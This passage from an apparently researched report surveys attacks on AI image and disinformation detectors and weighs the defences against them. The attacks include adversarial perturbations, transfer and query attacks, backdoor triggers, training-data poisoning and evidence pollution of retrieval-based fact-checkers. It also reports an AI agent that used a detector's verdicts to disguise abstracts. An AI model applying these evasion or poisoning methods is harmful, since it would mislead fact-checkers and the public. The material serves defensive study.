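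At its recommended threshold, Hive caught more of the fake Chameleon pictures under a stronger attack than under a weaker one (82% instead of 72%), but it accepted fewer of the genuine ones (69% instead of 82%). Mavali and colleagues suggest that the added noise itself resembled a sign of AI generation. It may therefore be easier for an attacker to get a genuine photograph flagged as fake than to get a fake accepted.

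The result shows that keeping a model secret doesn't make it immune, although Hive lost far less accuracy than the academic detectors did. The sample was small, Hive may have changed its model since, and the paper reports no Hive test on attacked pictures that had also been compressed.

### Replacing the part that changes most easily

The researchers also tested a defence. They replaced the CLIP model inside UnivFD with RobustCLIP, a version trained on adversarially altered pictures so that small changes to a picture affect its output less. They then retrained only the simple classifier on top.

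Under the strongest attack, the best version's AUROC rose from about zero to 75.7%, according to the paper's summary, though its table of results gives 72.2%. On unaltered pictures, that version's AUROC fell from 91.4% to 84.4%. A milder version lost only 3.1 points on unaltered pictures but resisted the attack less well.

Even with an AUROC above 70%, the best version caught 29.7% of attacked fakes at a 5% false positive rate, so a service that must keep false alarms low would still miss most of them. These attacks were reused from the earlier experiments, and an adversary who designed one for the robust model might do better.

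Detectors that judge a picture by how well an autoencoder rebuilds it have a similar weakness. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports that an attack computed for one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used two others. Hiding which autoencoder a service uses would therefore give little protection. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for attackers who know neither the target's training data nor its method.

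### Whether reading the text as well protects a detector

A multimodal detector has two inputs, so altering only the picture might not be enough to fool it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* on five detectors that were among the best at the time. Each converted the picture and the text into lists of numbers, joined the lists and classified the result. All five used the same downloadable network, VGG19, to process the picture.

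In one study, researchers applied five adversarial attacks, three to pictures and two to text, on posts from Twitter and Weibo. The detectors judged more than 70% of unaltered posts correctly. Changing only the picture reduced accuracy to about 30%, while changing only the text lowered it by less than 10 percentage points. Changing both reduced accuracy further. In one example, the MVAE detector still caught a false post after a change to either the picture or the text, but missed it after both were changed.

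To learn why the picture mattered so much, Chen and colleagues swapped pictures and texts between true and false posts about the same event. Swapping the texts made little difference, but giving false posts genuine pictures reduced accuracy on those posts to 6.44%. The detectors were mostly classifying the picture, so their text input could not protect them.

The training data probably explains some of this. Many pictures in the widely used Twitter collection that VERITE's developers examined were edited, and a detector trained on such posts may learn little from the text. The oldest of the five detectors, Att-RNN, was slightly less accurate than the others on ordinary posts but resisted the attacks better. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to its design, which links parts of the picture to the words.

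Shrinking the attacked pictures before classification raised accuracy by more than 30 points. That defence now looks weaker, because the strongest attack in the Mavali study accounts for random resizing when it computes its changes, and it still reduced AUROC to 1.5% after the pictures were shrunk and compressed.

Chen and colleagues also tested two backdoor attacks, which tamper with the detector's training. A malicious developer adds a marker, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them the label the attacker wants. The model should then behave normally except on posts that contain the trigger. A company that buys a trained model, or pays an outside firm to train one, may receive a detector that passes an accuracy test but lets selected posts through.

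In one experiment, the researchers added a meaningless word to the end of some training texts and labelled those posts real. The accuracy of the detector BDANN dropped to 63.7% when half of the training examples contained the word. Poisoning half a training set would be difficult in practice, and a buyer who tested the model on ordinary posts might notice the loss. Adding small groups of bright pixels to pictures also worked, and did unusual damage when the altered pictures happened to show events that appeared in many posts, such as Hurricane Sandy.

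Activation clustering is a defence that groups training examples by the model's internal responses to them and removes the groups that differ from the rest. With triggers in 10% of the examples, it restored accuracy to 88.4%, almost the level of a clean model. It needs access to the training data, which a buyer of a finished model may not have.

**What newer systems add.** A second input can still be useful, despite the weaknesses of these five older detectors. *MM-FusionNet* (2025) describes a detector that learns how much weight to give each input and keeps working when either is missing. Its F1 was 88.7% without the text, compared with 88.5% for a model trained on pictures alone, and 91.9% without the picture, compared with 91.7% for a text-only model. These tests didn't involve an attack, however, and a deliberately misleading picture is harder to handle than a missing one because the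 detector has no obvious reason to ignore it.

Changes to either the text or the picture can mislead vision-language models. *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025) found that changing the text lowered the models' F1 by 3.3% on average, and changing the picture lowered it by 2.5%. Changing both lowered performance the most. One version of Llama 3.2, fine-tuned for the task, lost 22.4 points of accuracy and fell to 53.5%, according to the paper's results table (the body of the paper gives the loss as 26.4%). Some of the text changes were negations, which can alter the claim itself, so some of the loss may not be due to a weakness in the detector.

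Misleading text can also make such a model misread an unaltered picture. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) took questions about pictures that models could answer correctly and added persuasive text that contradicted the pictures. The models then got some of the questions wrong. The text used repetition, logical arguments, appeals to authority and emotional appeals, much like the malicious comments in the CogniDir study. The text of a false post might similarly mislead a multimodal detector about what the photograph plainly shows.

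*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the links between inputs, which let an attack on one affect how the model handles the other. Checks that run separately and use different evidence should give better protection. For example, a change meant to hide a generator's traces won't remove a 2011 news page that shows the same photograph. Young and colleagues warn, though, that an adversary can also make precise changes to a picture to avoid a match in a database of known images.

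### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a detector's training set. Young and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of attacks made without access to the model from 41% to 2% in Microsoft's own experiments. They expect adversarial training to stop less sophisticated adversaries.

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), of the French defence and technology company Thales, tested five detectors of manipulated faces against three attacks, including cases where the adversary's model or the pictures differed from those used in training. They trained every detector on one collection, FaceForensics++, and tested it on that collection and on another, Celeb-DF. One training strategy used examples calculated on the detector's own design, and the other used examples calculated on all five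 designs. The table shows the average share of attacked pictures that the detectors misjudged.

| Adversary's model | Test pictures | No adversarial training | Examples from own design | Examples from all five designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | Familiar collection | 85.7% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Different design | Familiar collection | 68.7% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Same design | New collection | 53.0% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
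| Different design | New collection | 55.8% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training almost eliminated the errors on familiar pictures when it covered the adversary's method and model, but it made the detectors slightly worse on the new collection. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of the attacks on the training collection, which didn't help with other pictures.

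The results for the new collection exaggerate the effect of the attacks because they include every wrong verdict, even those the detectors would have made anyway. Mavali and colleagues avoided this measure for that reason. Without an attack, the detectors' average AUROC on the new collection was only 79.8%.

Leaving one attack out of the training also weakened the defence. When the researchers trained on two of the three attacks and tested on the third, the third succeeded on 30% to 36% of pictures, even when the pictures came from the familiar collection and the adversary used the same design. A service can train only on the attacks its engineers know about, so a low error rate on those is weak evidence that the detector will withstand a new one.

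Adversarial training in this study barely reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. AUROC on the familiar collection was between 94.3% and 95.5%, compared with 95.4% for the original detectors, and it rose slightly on the new collection. RobustCLIP may have lost more, up to seven points, because it replaced the detector's whole feature extractor, whereas Thales left four-fifths of its training pictures unaltered.

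Multimodal systems need this training in the right place. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate the vulnerability of each input from two quantities. One is how steeply the loss rises when that input changes, which they call the gradient, and the other is the size of the list of numbers that represents the input:

vulnerability share = (gradient × size) / (sum of gradient × size over all inputs)

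In an invented example, both lists have size 4, but the gradient is 3 for the picture and 1 for the text. The products are 12 and 4, so the picture accounts for 75% of the vulnerability. An adversary who can make only a limited total change would do best to put most of it into the picture, and a defender should give the picture more attention in training. Zhang and colleagues do this by adding a penalty for steep gradients. They leave size out of the penalty because a model could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its lists towards zero, which would lose information. The method improved robustness by 12.7%, 22.2% and 11.2% on three datasets, none of which contained fake news. The attacks also changed the models' internal numbers rather than actual pictures or words, so the gains on real posts could differ.

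Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the effect of adversarial training on a vision-language model depends on its picture encoder. The training made a model with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both normal and attacked pictures. When the encoder had already learned to resist attacks, the same training improved answers to questions about attacked pictures by 4.3%. Most of the progress came from the robust encoder itself, which gave a gain of 11.7% over earlier methods that insert a robust version of CLIP into an existing model.

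They also found a defence that takes less computation, for models that haven't been retrained. Applying strong random transformations to each picture before the model processes it raised performance on attacked pictures from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker in this test had access to the model but didn't know about the transformations. An attacker who expected them could account for them when computing the changes to the picture, as Diverse Input does with resizing. The test tasks were describing pictures and answering questions about them, so the effect on disinformation detection is also unknown.

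### What public access gives away

An adversary gains the most from downloadable weights, the numbers that define a trained model. With a copy of the model, the adversary can calculate the effect of every pixel change and test the result privately before posting. In the Thales study, the strongest attack succeeded on 99.6% of familiar pictures when the adversary had the same design and training data as the detector, and on 66.7% of pictures when both the design and the test collection were different.

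*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that an attack can target only the picture encoder of a vision-language model, which takes much less computing than attacking the whole system. The altered picture can then mislead other systems that use the same encoder. Attackers may therefore be able to fool a company's secret detector if it is built on a public encoder.

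An adversary can learn more from exact scores than from a verdict alone. Suppose a service gives a generated picture a score of 0.93 and a slightly altered copy 0.91. The adversary knows that the alteration helped a little. If the service had replied "AI-generated" both times, the adversary would have learned only that the alteration wasn't enough. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places can take 101 values, so each answer can carry up to 6.7 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 101), compared with at most one bit for a yes or no. Young and colleagues also warn that scores make it easier to estimate how the detector works and build an approximate copy.

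An adversary can accumulate this information through repeated queries. The AI agent that used Pangram's verdicts to learn how to disguise abstracts did this, and it got most of them past the detector. The query attack on pictures was much weaker, reducing average AUROC only to 73.8%. Mavali and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limit they set on the number of queries, which suggests that rate limits help.

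But a rate limit does nothing against a transfer attack. The pictures that misled Hive were computed using other detectors, and an adversary would need to submit each finished picture only once. Secrecy may still help, since Hive's AUROC fell to 76.6% while the academic detectors' fell to about zero. Hive was also a better detector before the attack, though, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from secrecy.

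*Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) introduces a detector and tests it on the assumption that the adversary can't access the model or see its answers. That assumption may suit a platform that screens uploads without revealing the results, but it doesn't suit a public checker or a platform that visibly labels posts, because adversaries can see those results. The paper claims robustness only to the attacks and alterations it tested.

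Young and colleagues recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting their requests, and withholding confidence scores. They want operators to know who the partners are, because an adversary could otherwise get round the limit by opening several accounts. These measures would block most query attacks, but they have three drawbacks.

Restricting access to a detector makes outside testing harder. Mavali and colleagues could test only 200 pictures because of the limit on Hive's free page. Reuters found the problem with Meta's tool because anyone could upload a cropped picture. If only approved partners had access, the company would choose who tests its detector.

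A tester who receives only yes-or-no answers also can't calculate AUROC or tell a badly set threshold from a detector that can no longer separate fakes from genuine pictures. Without the scores, testers couldn't have known that CLIPDetection's losses under compression came partly from its threshold.

Finally, fact-checkers who aren't partners lose a tool, and these may well be small organisations working in languages and regions where detection services perform worst. Partners also lose information, because scores of 0.55 and 0.99 justify different amounts of further checking but both appear only as "AI-generated".

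Tiered access would reduce these losses. The public could receive a coarse answer with an "uncertain" category and a moderate limit on requests. Fact-checkers and independent testers who pass an identity check could receive scores, higher limits and the right to publish what they find. Adversaries could still use transfer attacks, but those are possible under any access policy. Whether to release weights is harder to judge, because downloadable weights help adversaries most but also made most of the research in this section possible, including the experiments that uncovered the weaknesses of UnivFD and DRCT. Frequent updates would make old information less useful to an adversary, although the adapting detector that supports this idea has so far been shown to work only on text.

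### Whether forensic detection can keep pace

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove for pictures the limit that Ren and colleagues describe for text: detection becomes impossible if a generator reproduces the distribution of genuine pictures exactly. For any given picture, the best possible detector chooses whichever origin is more likely. Write p(x) for the probability of picture x among genuine pictures, q(x) for its probability among generated ones, and π and 1 − π for the shares of genuine and generated pictures in the test. The best achievable accuracy is then:

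sum over all pictures x of the larger of π × p(x) and (1 − π) × q(x)

Suppose every picture is either smooth or grainy, and half of the test pictures are genuine. Of the genuine pictures, 50% are smooth, compared with 80% of the generated ones. The best detector labels smooth pictures as generated and grainy ones as genuine. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. If the generator improves until only 50% of its pictures are smooth, the best possible accuracy falls to 50%.

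Pictures that a platform has processed reach this limit earlier, because compressing genuine and generated pictures in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart and usually makes it harder. A generator therefore only needs to produce pictures whose remaining flaws disappear in processing.

The experiments in the same paper are more encouraging for detection. Aczel and colleagues trained small diffusion models on 19 collections of pictures and then trained detectors on the output. Detection was easiest for collections of medium complexity. Generators copied very simple pictures almost perfectly, and in very varied collections smaller detectors couldn't separate the generators' mistakes from natural variety. Larger detectors did better on the varied collections, and the best one was almost perfect on most of the 19. On a collection of medical images, accuracy also rose as the resolution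 increased from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, because the generators had trouble keeping large pictures consistent. These generators were far smaller than commercial ones, and each detector had seen examples from the generator it faced, so the results show that generators can leave detectable flaws but don't establish that current ones do.

Recent detectors can be accurate when nobody is trying to fool them. FPD reached 96% accuracy on unaltered pictures in the DailyBench study. Young and colleagues estimate that proprietary detectors could reach about 95% accuracy or more on pictures from known generators. They call this speculation based on their own analyses, and their estimate excludes pictures altered to avoid detection.

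In the DailyBench study, detectors did far worse on new generators until the detectors were retrained. An operator must therefore collect new examples and retrain whenever an important generator appears, and fakes may get through in the meantime. Young and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" race and conclude that detectors can't provide high confidence. They also point out that people trust a better detector more, so its remaining errors do more harm. Someone who has seen a detector be right 95 times is likely to believe it the next time, even if it is wrong.

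The two sides disagree less than it seems. Aczel and colleagues' proof concerns a perfect generator, but detection can fail in practice without one. The optimistic results come from detectors that had recent training data and faced no adversary. Their accuracy indicates how well a service might screen ordinary AI pictures, most of whose makers have no reason to hide anything. The attack results are a better guide to how it would judge a picture from a well-resourced influence operation. Young and colleagues still consider forensic detectors the main defence against pictures from open-source or custom-built generators, whose users can leave out both the watermark and the provenance record.

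## Planting false evidence where the detector will search

A web search can reveal that an old photograph has been given a new caption, even when neither the pixels nor the wording looks suspicious. An adversary who expects such a search can plant false pages or pictures for it to find, a tactic called evidence pollution. The post stays unaltered, so pollution doesn't affect the forensic detector, the watermark check or the comparison of picture with caption.

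### How a service that searches reaches a verdict

The invented Houston post, with its false caption on a 2011 photograph of a Brisbane flood, shows where false material can enter.

| Stage | What the service does | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the caption into search terms and sends the photograph to a reverse image search | Word the caption so that the search misses the best evidence, as in DECEIVE-AFC |
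| Search | Collects, say, the ten best-matching pages | Publish pages that carry the photograph and call it Houston |
| Comparison | Has a model compare the pages with the caption | Write the pages so that the model finds them credible |
| Verdict | Returns a label, often with an explanation | Study the explanation to see which evidence mattered |

Many research systems rank pages by their cosine similarity to the claim, the same measure that CLIP-based detectors use to compare a picture with a caption. If the tenth-best genuine page has a similarity of 0.71, a planted page that repeats the claim in similar words might score 0.85 and push it out of the top ten. Public search engines also consider a site's links and reputation, so a new site starts at a disadvantage.

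A high rank isn't enough, though. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, point out that earlier attacks often optimised a passage only for its rank. These attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time, but the passages were gibberish, which the model that reads them can ignore. A persuasive page in fortieth place is equally useless, because the model never reads it. The two requirements multiply:

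chance of changing the verdict = chance that the search returns the page × chance that the page then sways the model

If a detector has a 10% chance of retrieving a planted page, and the page has a 40% chance of changing the verdict once retrieved, the page changes the verdict 4% of the time. Most experiments measure only the second probability, so their results overstate what an adversary could do to a live service.

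### Fifty-three attacks and thirteen defences

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, sorted the published attacks by what the adversary changes.

| What the adversary changes | Attacks | Attacks with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 38 | 10 |
| The evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Thirteen of the 53 attacks (24.5%) have defences, so Qazi and colleagues are right to repeat that fewer than a quarter do. Even 13 is generous, because it includes an attack that makes a claim depend on several dates, which Liu and colleagues elsewhere list as unsolved. Only two of the 13 evidence attacks have defences, the lowest proportion of any type.

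An attacker can also target the claim, either by rewording it or by writing a harder one. When researchers rephrased claims as casual conversation, one Wikipedia search tool found only 72.2% of the relevant documents, down from 90%.

Attacks on the evidence either add false material or hide true material. In one attack, adding more fabricated articles lowered a system's accuracy further. Another rewrote genuine evidence to leave out the details that settled the claim, which could change a correct verdict to "not enough information". On the web, this second attack would require editing other people's pages, which is possible on Wikipedia but rarely elsewhere.

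Attacks that change both the claim and the evidence use new pairs to expose a shortcut. In one common dataset, phrases such as "did not" tend to appear with a particular verdict, so a model can guess the verdict without reading the evidence. When researchers wrote pairs that removed this hint, accuracy fell by more than 20 points to below 60%. This shows a flaw in how developers train and test fact-checkers, rather than something an adversary does to a live service.

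The Fact2Fiction attack exploits the explanations that fact-checkers publish with their verdicts. It splits a claim into parts, as the fact-checker does, and uses the explanation to write false evidence about each part. It succeeded against two systems that plan their own searches, including DEFAME, which was also in the DECEIVE-AFC test. Explanations help honest users, but they also help attackers, as exact scores do.

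### When the search returns planted material

Liu and colleagues found that most attacks targeted text. Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested planted text and pictures together in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*. The detectors they tested gather text from pages that carry the photograph, and pictures from a search for the caption. GPT-4 wrote extra text about the person or thing in the caption, or text that supported or refuted the caption. An image generator redrew the pictures with new angles and backgrounds. The researchers added all of this to the genuine evidence for 7,264 NewsCLIPpings items and 662 VERITE items. The table gives the detectors' accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

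| Detector | NewsCLIPpings, genuine evidence | NewsCLIPpings, polluted | VERITE, genuine evidence | VERITE, polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 84.3% | 71.8% | 67.3% | 55.9% |
| RED-DOT | 85.0% | 73.8% | 64.3% | 48.8% |
| SNIFFER | 88.9% | 76.4% | 73.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 64.3% |

The losses range from 9.6 to 15.5 points. Planted text alone caused losses of 8 to 12 points, and planted pictures alone caused losses of 2 to 9. After text about Nick Clegg campaigning in Oldham was planted, SNIFFER still detected that the picture of Tim Henman didn't match the caption about Clegg, but it now accepted the post.

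The researchers added the planted items directly to the evidence, where they made up about half of the total. This assumes that the adversary can already get those items ranked high enough for a search to retrieve them. Yan and colleagues support the assumption with a study of news recommendation, in which generated items could take more than half of the top five places, but a recommender is a different system from a web search. A half share is plausible for a rumour that no newsroom has covered, but unlikely for a storm in Houston that newspapers and weather services are reporting on. When only a quarter of the evidence was planted, CCN still lost 5.1 points and SNIFFER 7.6.

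In another respect, the test was easier than a real attack. The researchers chose at random whether each planted text would support the caption, refute it or only discuss its subject, so some of the texts pointed towards the correct verdict. Someone promoting the Houston post would plant only supporting texts.

*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) separated the effects of text and pictures with a test called QIMG-7. The test pairs each of 110 factual questions with genuine or false text, and with either a genuine picture or one of seven kinds of misleading picture. The misleading pictures include ones with a false caption, ones taken from another question, ones with a false statement written into the image, and edited scenes. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well trusted evidence supported it.

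GPT-4o-mini scored 0.908 on average with genuine text as evidence. With false text it scored 0.490, worse than the 0.768 it scored with no evidence. When the text was genuine, misleading pictures changed the scores by at most 0.026.

Planted pictures could still harm a detection service. The model could answer the questions from text, so it had little reason to use the pictures, and nobody asked it to judge a post. Planted pictures did more damage in Yan's test, where the detectors had to decide whether a picture belonged with its caption. The adversary in QIMG-7 also had more control than a real one would, because the researchers altered the evidence after the search had returned it, so the altered evidence didn't have to rank well enough to be found. The results are useful for comparing defences, but not for predicting how often a live service would fail.

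### Planting evidence before training

False evidence can also reach a detector while its developers are training it. Qazi and colleagues tested this on two sets of fact-checked claims, RAWFC (1,612 training claims, three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (10,065 training claims, six possible verdicts). For every training claim, a language model wrote five confident sentences that supported a wrong verdict. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to cover sick leave, one sentence cited internal audits that supposedly found no such campaign.

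The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW evidence. Because the model had written them to match particular claims, they filled as much as 35.2% of the places in the search results. The largest drop on LIAR-RAW came in a single run, where F1 fell from 28.0% to 14.8%, a relative loss of 46.9%. The detector was already poor before the attack. Averaged over five runs, F1 fell from about 27% to 14% on LIAR-RAW and by about four points on RAWFC.

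The researchers contaminated only the training evidence, and the detector searched clean evidence during the test, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a live search returns a planted page. The damage probably came from what the detector learned in training. If training often pairs true claims with sentences that deny them, the detector learns to give denials less weight and may then misjudge genuine denials.

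This attack requires a lot of knowledge about the detector and its training data. Qazi and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the design of the search and the classifier, and their planted sentences covered every training claim. They cite earlier work showing that an adversary could insert content into widely used web datasets for under $60 by buying expired web domains and timing edits to Wikipedia. But an adversary who does this may still not know which claims a developer will train on. A company that regularly collects fresh web pages for retraining, or trains on a public list of claims, is more exposed than one with a fixed, private collection.

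### What real campaigns have put online

The largest known example of mass planting is the Pravda network, which VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, named Portal Kombat. El Español's *La granja de 'bots' rusa en Crimea que entrena a la IA* (2026) reports that TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea, runs the network under an engineer whom the EU has sanctioned. It concludes that the network is set up mainly for the programs that copy web pages for AI companies, and less for human readers. The network publishes in Catalan, Galician and Basque as well as in widely spoken languages. Fewer genuine pages exist in these smaller languages, so a planted page faces less competition.

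NewsGuard counted about 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. It also asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and they repeated the false claims 33% of the time, according to PSM's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою* (2026). Some chatbots cited the network's own sites. But in a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots named the network as a source for only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

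NewsGuard counted how often chatbots repeated a story, which they could have picked up elsewhere. NDR counted citations, which miss any of the network's material that reached a chatbot through another site. NDR's journalists warn that the network also uses Wikipedia. To measure the network's own contribution, a tester would need to know how often chatbots repeat similar false stories that the network never spread.

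Centrum.cz also cites research by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as showing that 250 documents are enough to insert information into a model of any size. That experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than training them to repeat a false claim about a war.

The Iranian operation with the seven invented reporters, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, placed far fewer articles, but in real outlets. Almost 100 appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators had ChatGPT fit their drafts to each outlet's submission rules and then write an email to the editor. One article reached the Port St. Joe Star in Florida through PeaceVoice, a service the paper had used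 for years. The publisher trusted that relationship and didn't check the writer's identity, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*.

Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* notes that OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* attributes the operation to agents of the Iranian regime, which OpenAI didn't establish. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at four on a six-point scale, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026).

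Many of the articles were opinion pieces, with headlines such as "Why Trump Blinked on Iran". The bylines were false, but an opinion piece may contain few statements that a fact-checker could call true or false. A detection service that retrieved one might therefore adopt its slant, or count it as another independent source, even if the piece contained no outright lie.

OpenAI exposed a Russian operation at the same time, and part of it would be even harder to catch by searching. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the operators' claim that they posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a member of the European Parliament reacted publicly after a Polish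 news report. A service that checked the story would find honest reports of a real event, but none that revealed who had arranged it.

Little is known about how these campaigns affect detection services. NewsGuard and NDR tested general chatbots, which many people use to check posts, but they didn't submit pictures with captions to a dedicated detector. The accounts of the Iranian operation describe where the articles appeared and how much attention they drew, but not whether any automated checker retrieved them. We also don't know how many detection companies already exclude Portal Kombat's sites. The best evidence of a risk is indirect. Chatbots repeated the accusation against a Texas Senate candidate before fact-checkers had widely covered it, which is when planted pages would matter most.

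### Weighting sources

The simplest defence is to trust some sites more than others. Suppose a service gives a national newspaper a weight of 0.9 and an unknown site a weight of 0.1. Six planted pages on unknown sites then add up to 0.6, and one report in the national paper outweighs them. But if only a small weekly in the flooded town has reported the story, its weight of 0.1 is less than the planted pages' 0.6, and the service may flag a genuine post as false.

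Yan and colleagues tested a cruder version that kept only evidence from the million most popular websites. The table compares it with other defences against their planted evidence.

| Defence | SNIFFER, NewsCLIPpings | SNIFFER, VERITE | GPT-4o, NewsCLIPpings | GPT-4o, VERITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 59.4% | 77.7% | 64.3% |
| Popular websites only | 73.7% | 60.2% | 76.9% | 64.6% |
| Classifier that screens out planted items | 79.0% | 69.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% |
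| Warning in the model's instructions | 79.5% | 69.5% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Vote among groups of evidence | 68.5% | 64.8% | 72.3% | 65.0% |
| Matching evidence across picture and text | 88.8% | 72.8% | 88.0% | 75.4% |

The popularity filter barely helped on VERITE and made results worse on NewsCLIPpings. It let through false posts on social media sites and forums because those sites are popular, and it discarded genuine reports from small local outlets. It would also have let through any of the Iranian articles that appeared on popular sites.

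Finer distinctions between sources would do less harm. Daily Kos, a US news site that carried work by one of the Iranian personas, has a community section where anyone can post without prior staff review. A service could give that section less weight than the site's staff reports. It could also block sites that investigators have tied to a known network, which wouldn't harm small honest outlets unless someone listed them by mistake. A blocklist can't stop a site that nobody has identified yet, though, or a planted article in an otherwise trustworthy outlet.

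### Cross-checking

Yan and colleagues got the best result in the table when they ranked text by how well it fitted the photograph, and pictures by how well they fitted the caption. Detectors often favour text that resembles the caption, and planted text is written from the caption. The top-ranked text was genuine 73% of the time when ranked against the photograph, compared with 61% when ranked against the caption. Yan and colleagues also checked whether the text closest to the caption agreed with the photograph. In the Henman case, this brought back the report of the tennis player's funeral, and SNIFFER rejected the post again.

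The method should work less well on the Houston post, because a page about a flood in Houston fits a photograph of any flood. An adversary who knew about the defence could also describe the photograph in the planted text, an attack the researchers didn't test.

Services can also compare the pages with one another. GLAD, the defence that Qazi and colleagues propose, gives each retrieved passage a coherence score, which is its average similarity to the other passages:

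coherence = (sum of its similarities to the other passages) / (number of other passages)

In an invented example, the search returns three genuine passages and one planted one. The genuine passages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.6 to the planted one. Each passage's score is its average similarity to the other three, so each genuine passage scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8 and the planted one scores 0.6, which makes it stand out. If the search returns three similar planted passages and one genuine one, the scores reverse and the genuine passage looks suspicious.

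GLAD combines this score with a vocabulary comparison, then keeps the ten least suspicious of 20 passages. It removed 70% to 86% of the planted passages, though discarding ten at random would remove about half. On LIAR-RAW it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1, and on clean evidence it changed F1 by no more than about one point. Qazi and colleagues didn't test it against an adversary who knew how it worked.

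Counting pages is therefore a poor way to cross-check a claim, as the voting results in the table suggest. The number of independent origins matters more, and large networks have few. NDR traced 80% of the sources behind Portal Kombat's German articles to Telegram channels. Documents from a different Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, included a plan for about 200,000 web pages to influence six AI platforms. Bloomberg's reporters confirmed 42 of the agency's sites, almost all at one Russian internet address, according to the Ukrainian summary in iPress' *Bloomberg*. A service that grouped pages by shared hosting, copied text and common sources would count those sites as one vote. But news sites also copy honest news agency reports, so grouping should reduce the number of votes without marking the pages as false.

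In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, former CIA officer Anthony Vinci recommends comparing several news sources and asking more than one chatbot. A second chatbot helps less if both search the same pages.

### Declining to judge

When the evidence looks unreliable, a service can ignore it or give no verdict. Eletter and colleagues tested the first option with a simple gate that classified the retrieved text as reliable or unreliable. When the gate rejected the text, the model answered from memory. With false text, this raised the average score from 0.490 to 0.765. With genuine text, it lowered the score from 0.908 to 0.836, because the gate sometimes rejected good evidence. A more elaborate version, which also compared the candidate answers, scored 0.751 with false text and 0.881 with genuine text.

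The outcome depends on how well the model judges evidence. With Llama 3.2, the elaborate version lowered the score on false text from 0.376 to 0.255. Answering from memory also works better for old facts than for news, because a model's training data can't include a storm that happened later. For the Houston post, a service that judges its search results unreliable should answer "not enough evidence".

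That answer avoids a false verdict, but it has drawbacks. An adversary who wants a fake to stay online may be satisfied if the service can't decide. The service will also decline to give a verdict more often on genuine posts from places with little news coverage, and people may take "unverified" to mean "false". The service can reduce these problems by explaining why it couldn't decide and checking again when more reporting exists.

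Planted evidence can also mislead human reviewers. Yan and colleagues asked 20 people to judge ten false posts before and after reading planted evidence. The evidence led them to reverse 42% of the verdicts they had first got right. They recognised 74% of the planted pictures as AI-generated, but only 30% of the planted text. Besides the pages that the search returned, reviewers therefore need to know when each page appeared, who runs the site and which pages share a source.

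## Verdicts against genuine pictures, and misuse of the service

Several defences against evasion make a service more likely to flag posts, including genuine ones. Where fakes are rare, a larger share of the flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded pictures are fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine pictures. It will flag 95 fakes and 198 of the 9,900 genuine pictures, so only 95 of its 293 flags (32%) will be right.

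The same detector looks much better when more of the pictures are fake.

| Fakes among 10,000 pictures | Fakes flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

A fact-checker who examines only suspicious pictures may face the conditions in the bottom row, while a platform that screens every upload is probably closer to the top row.

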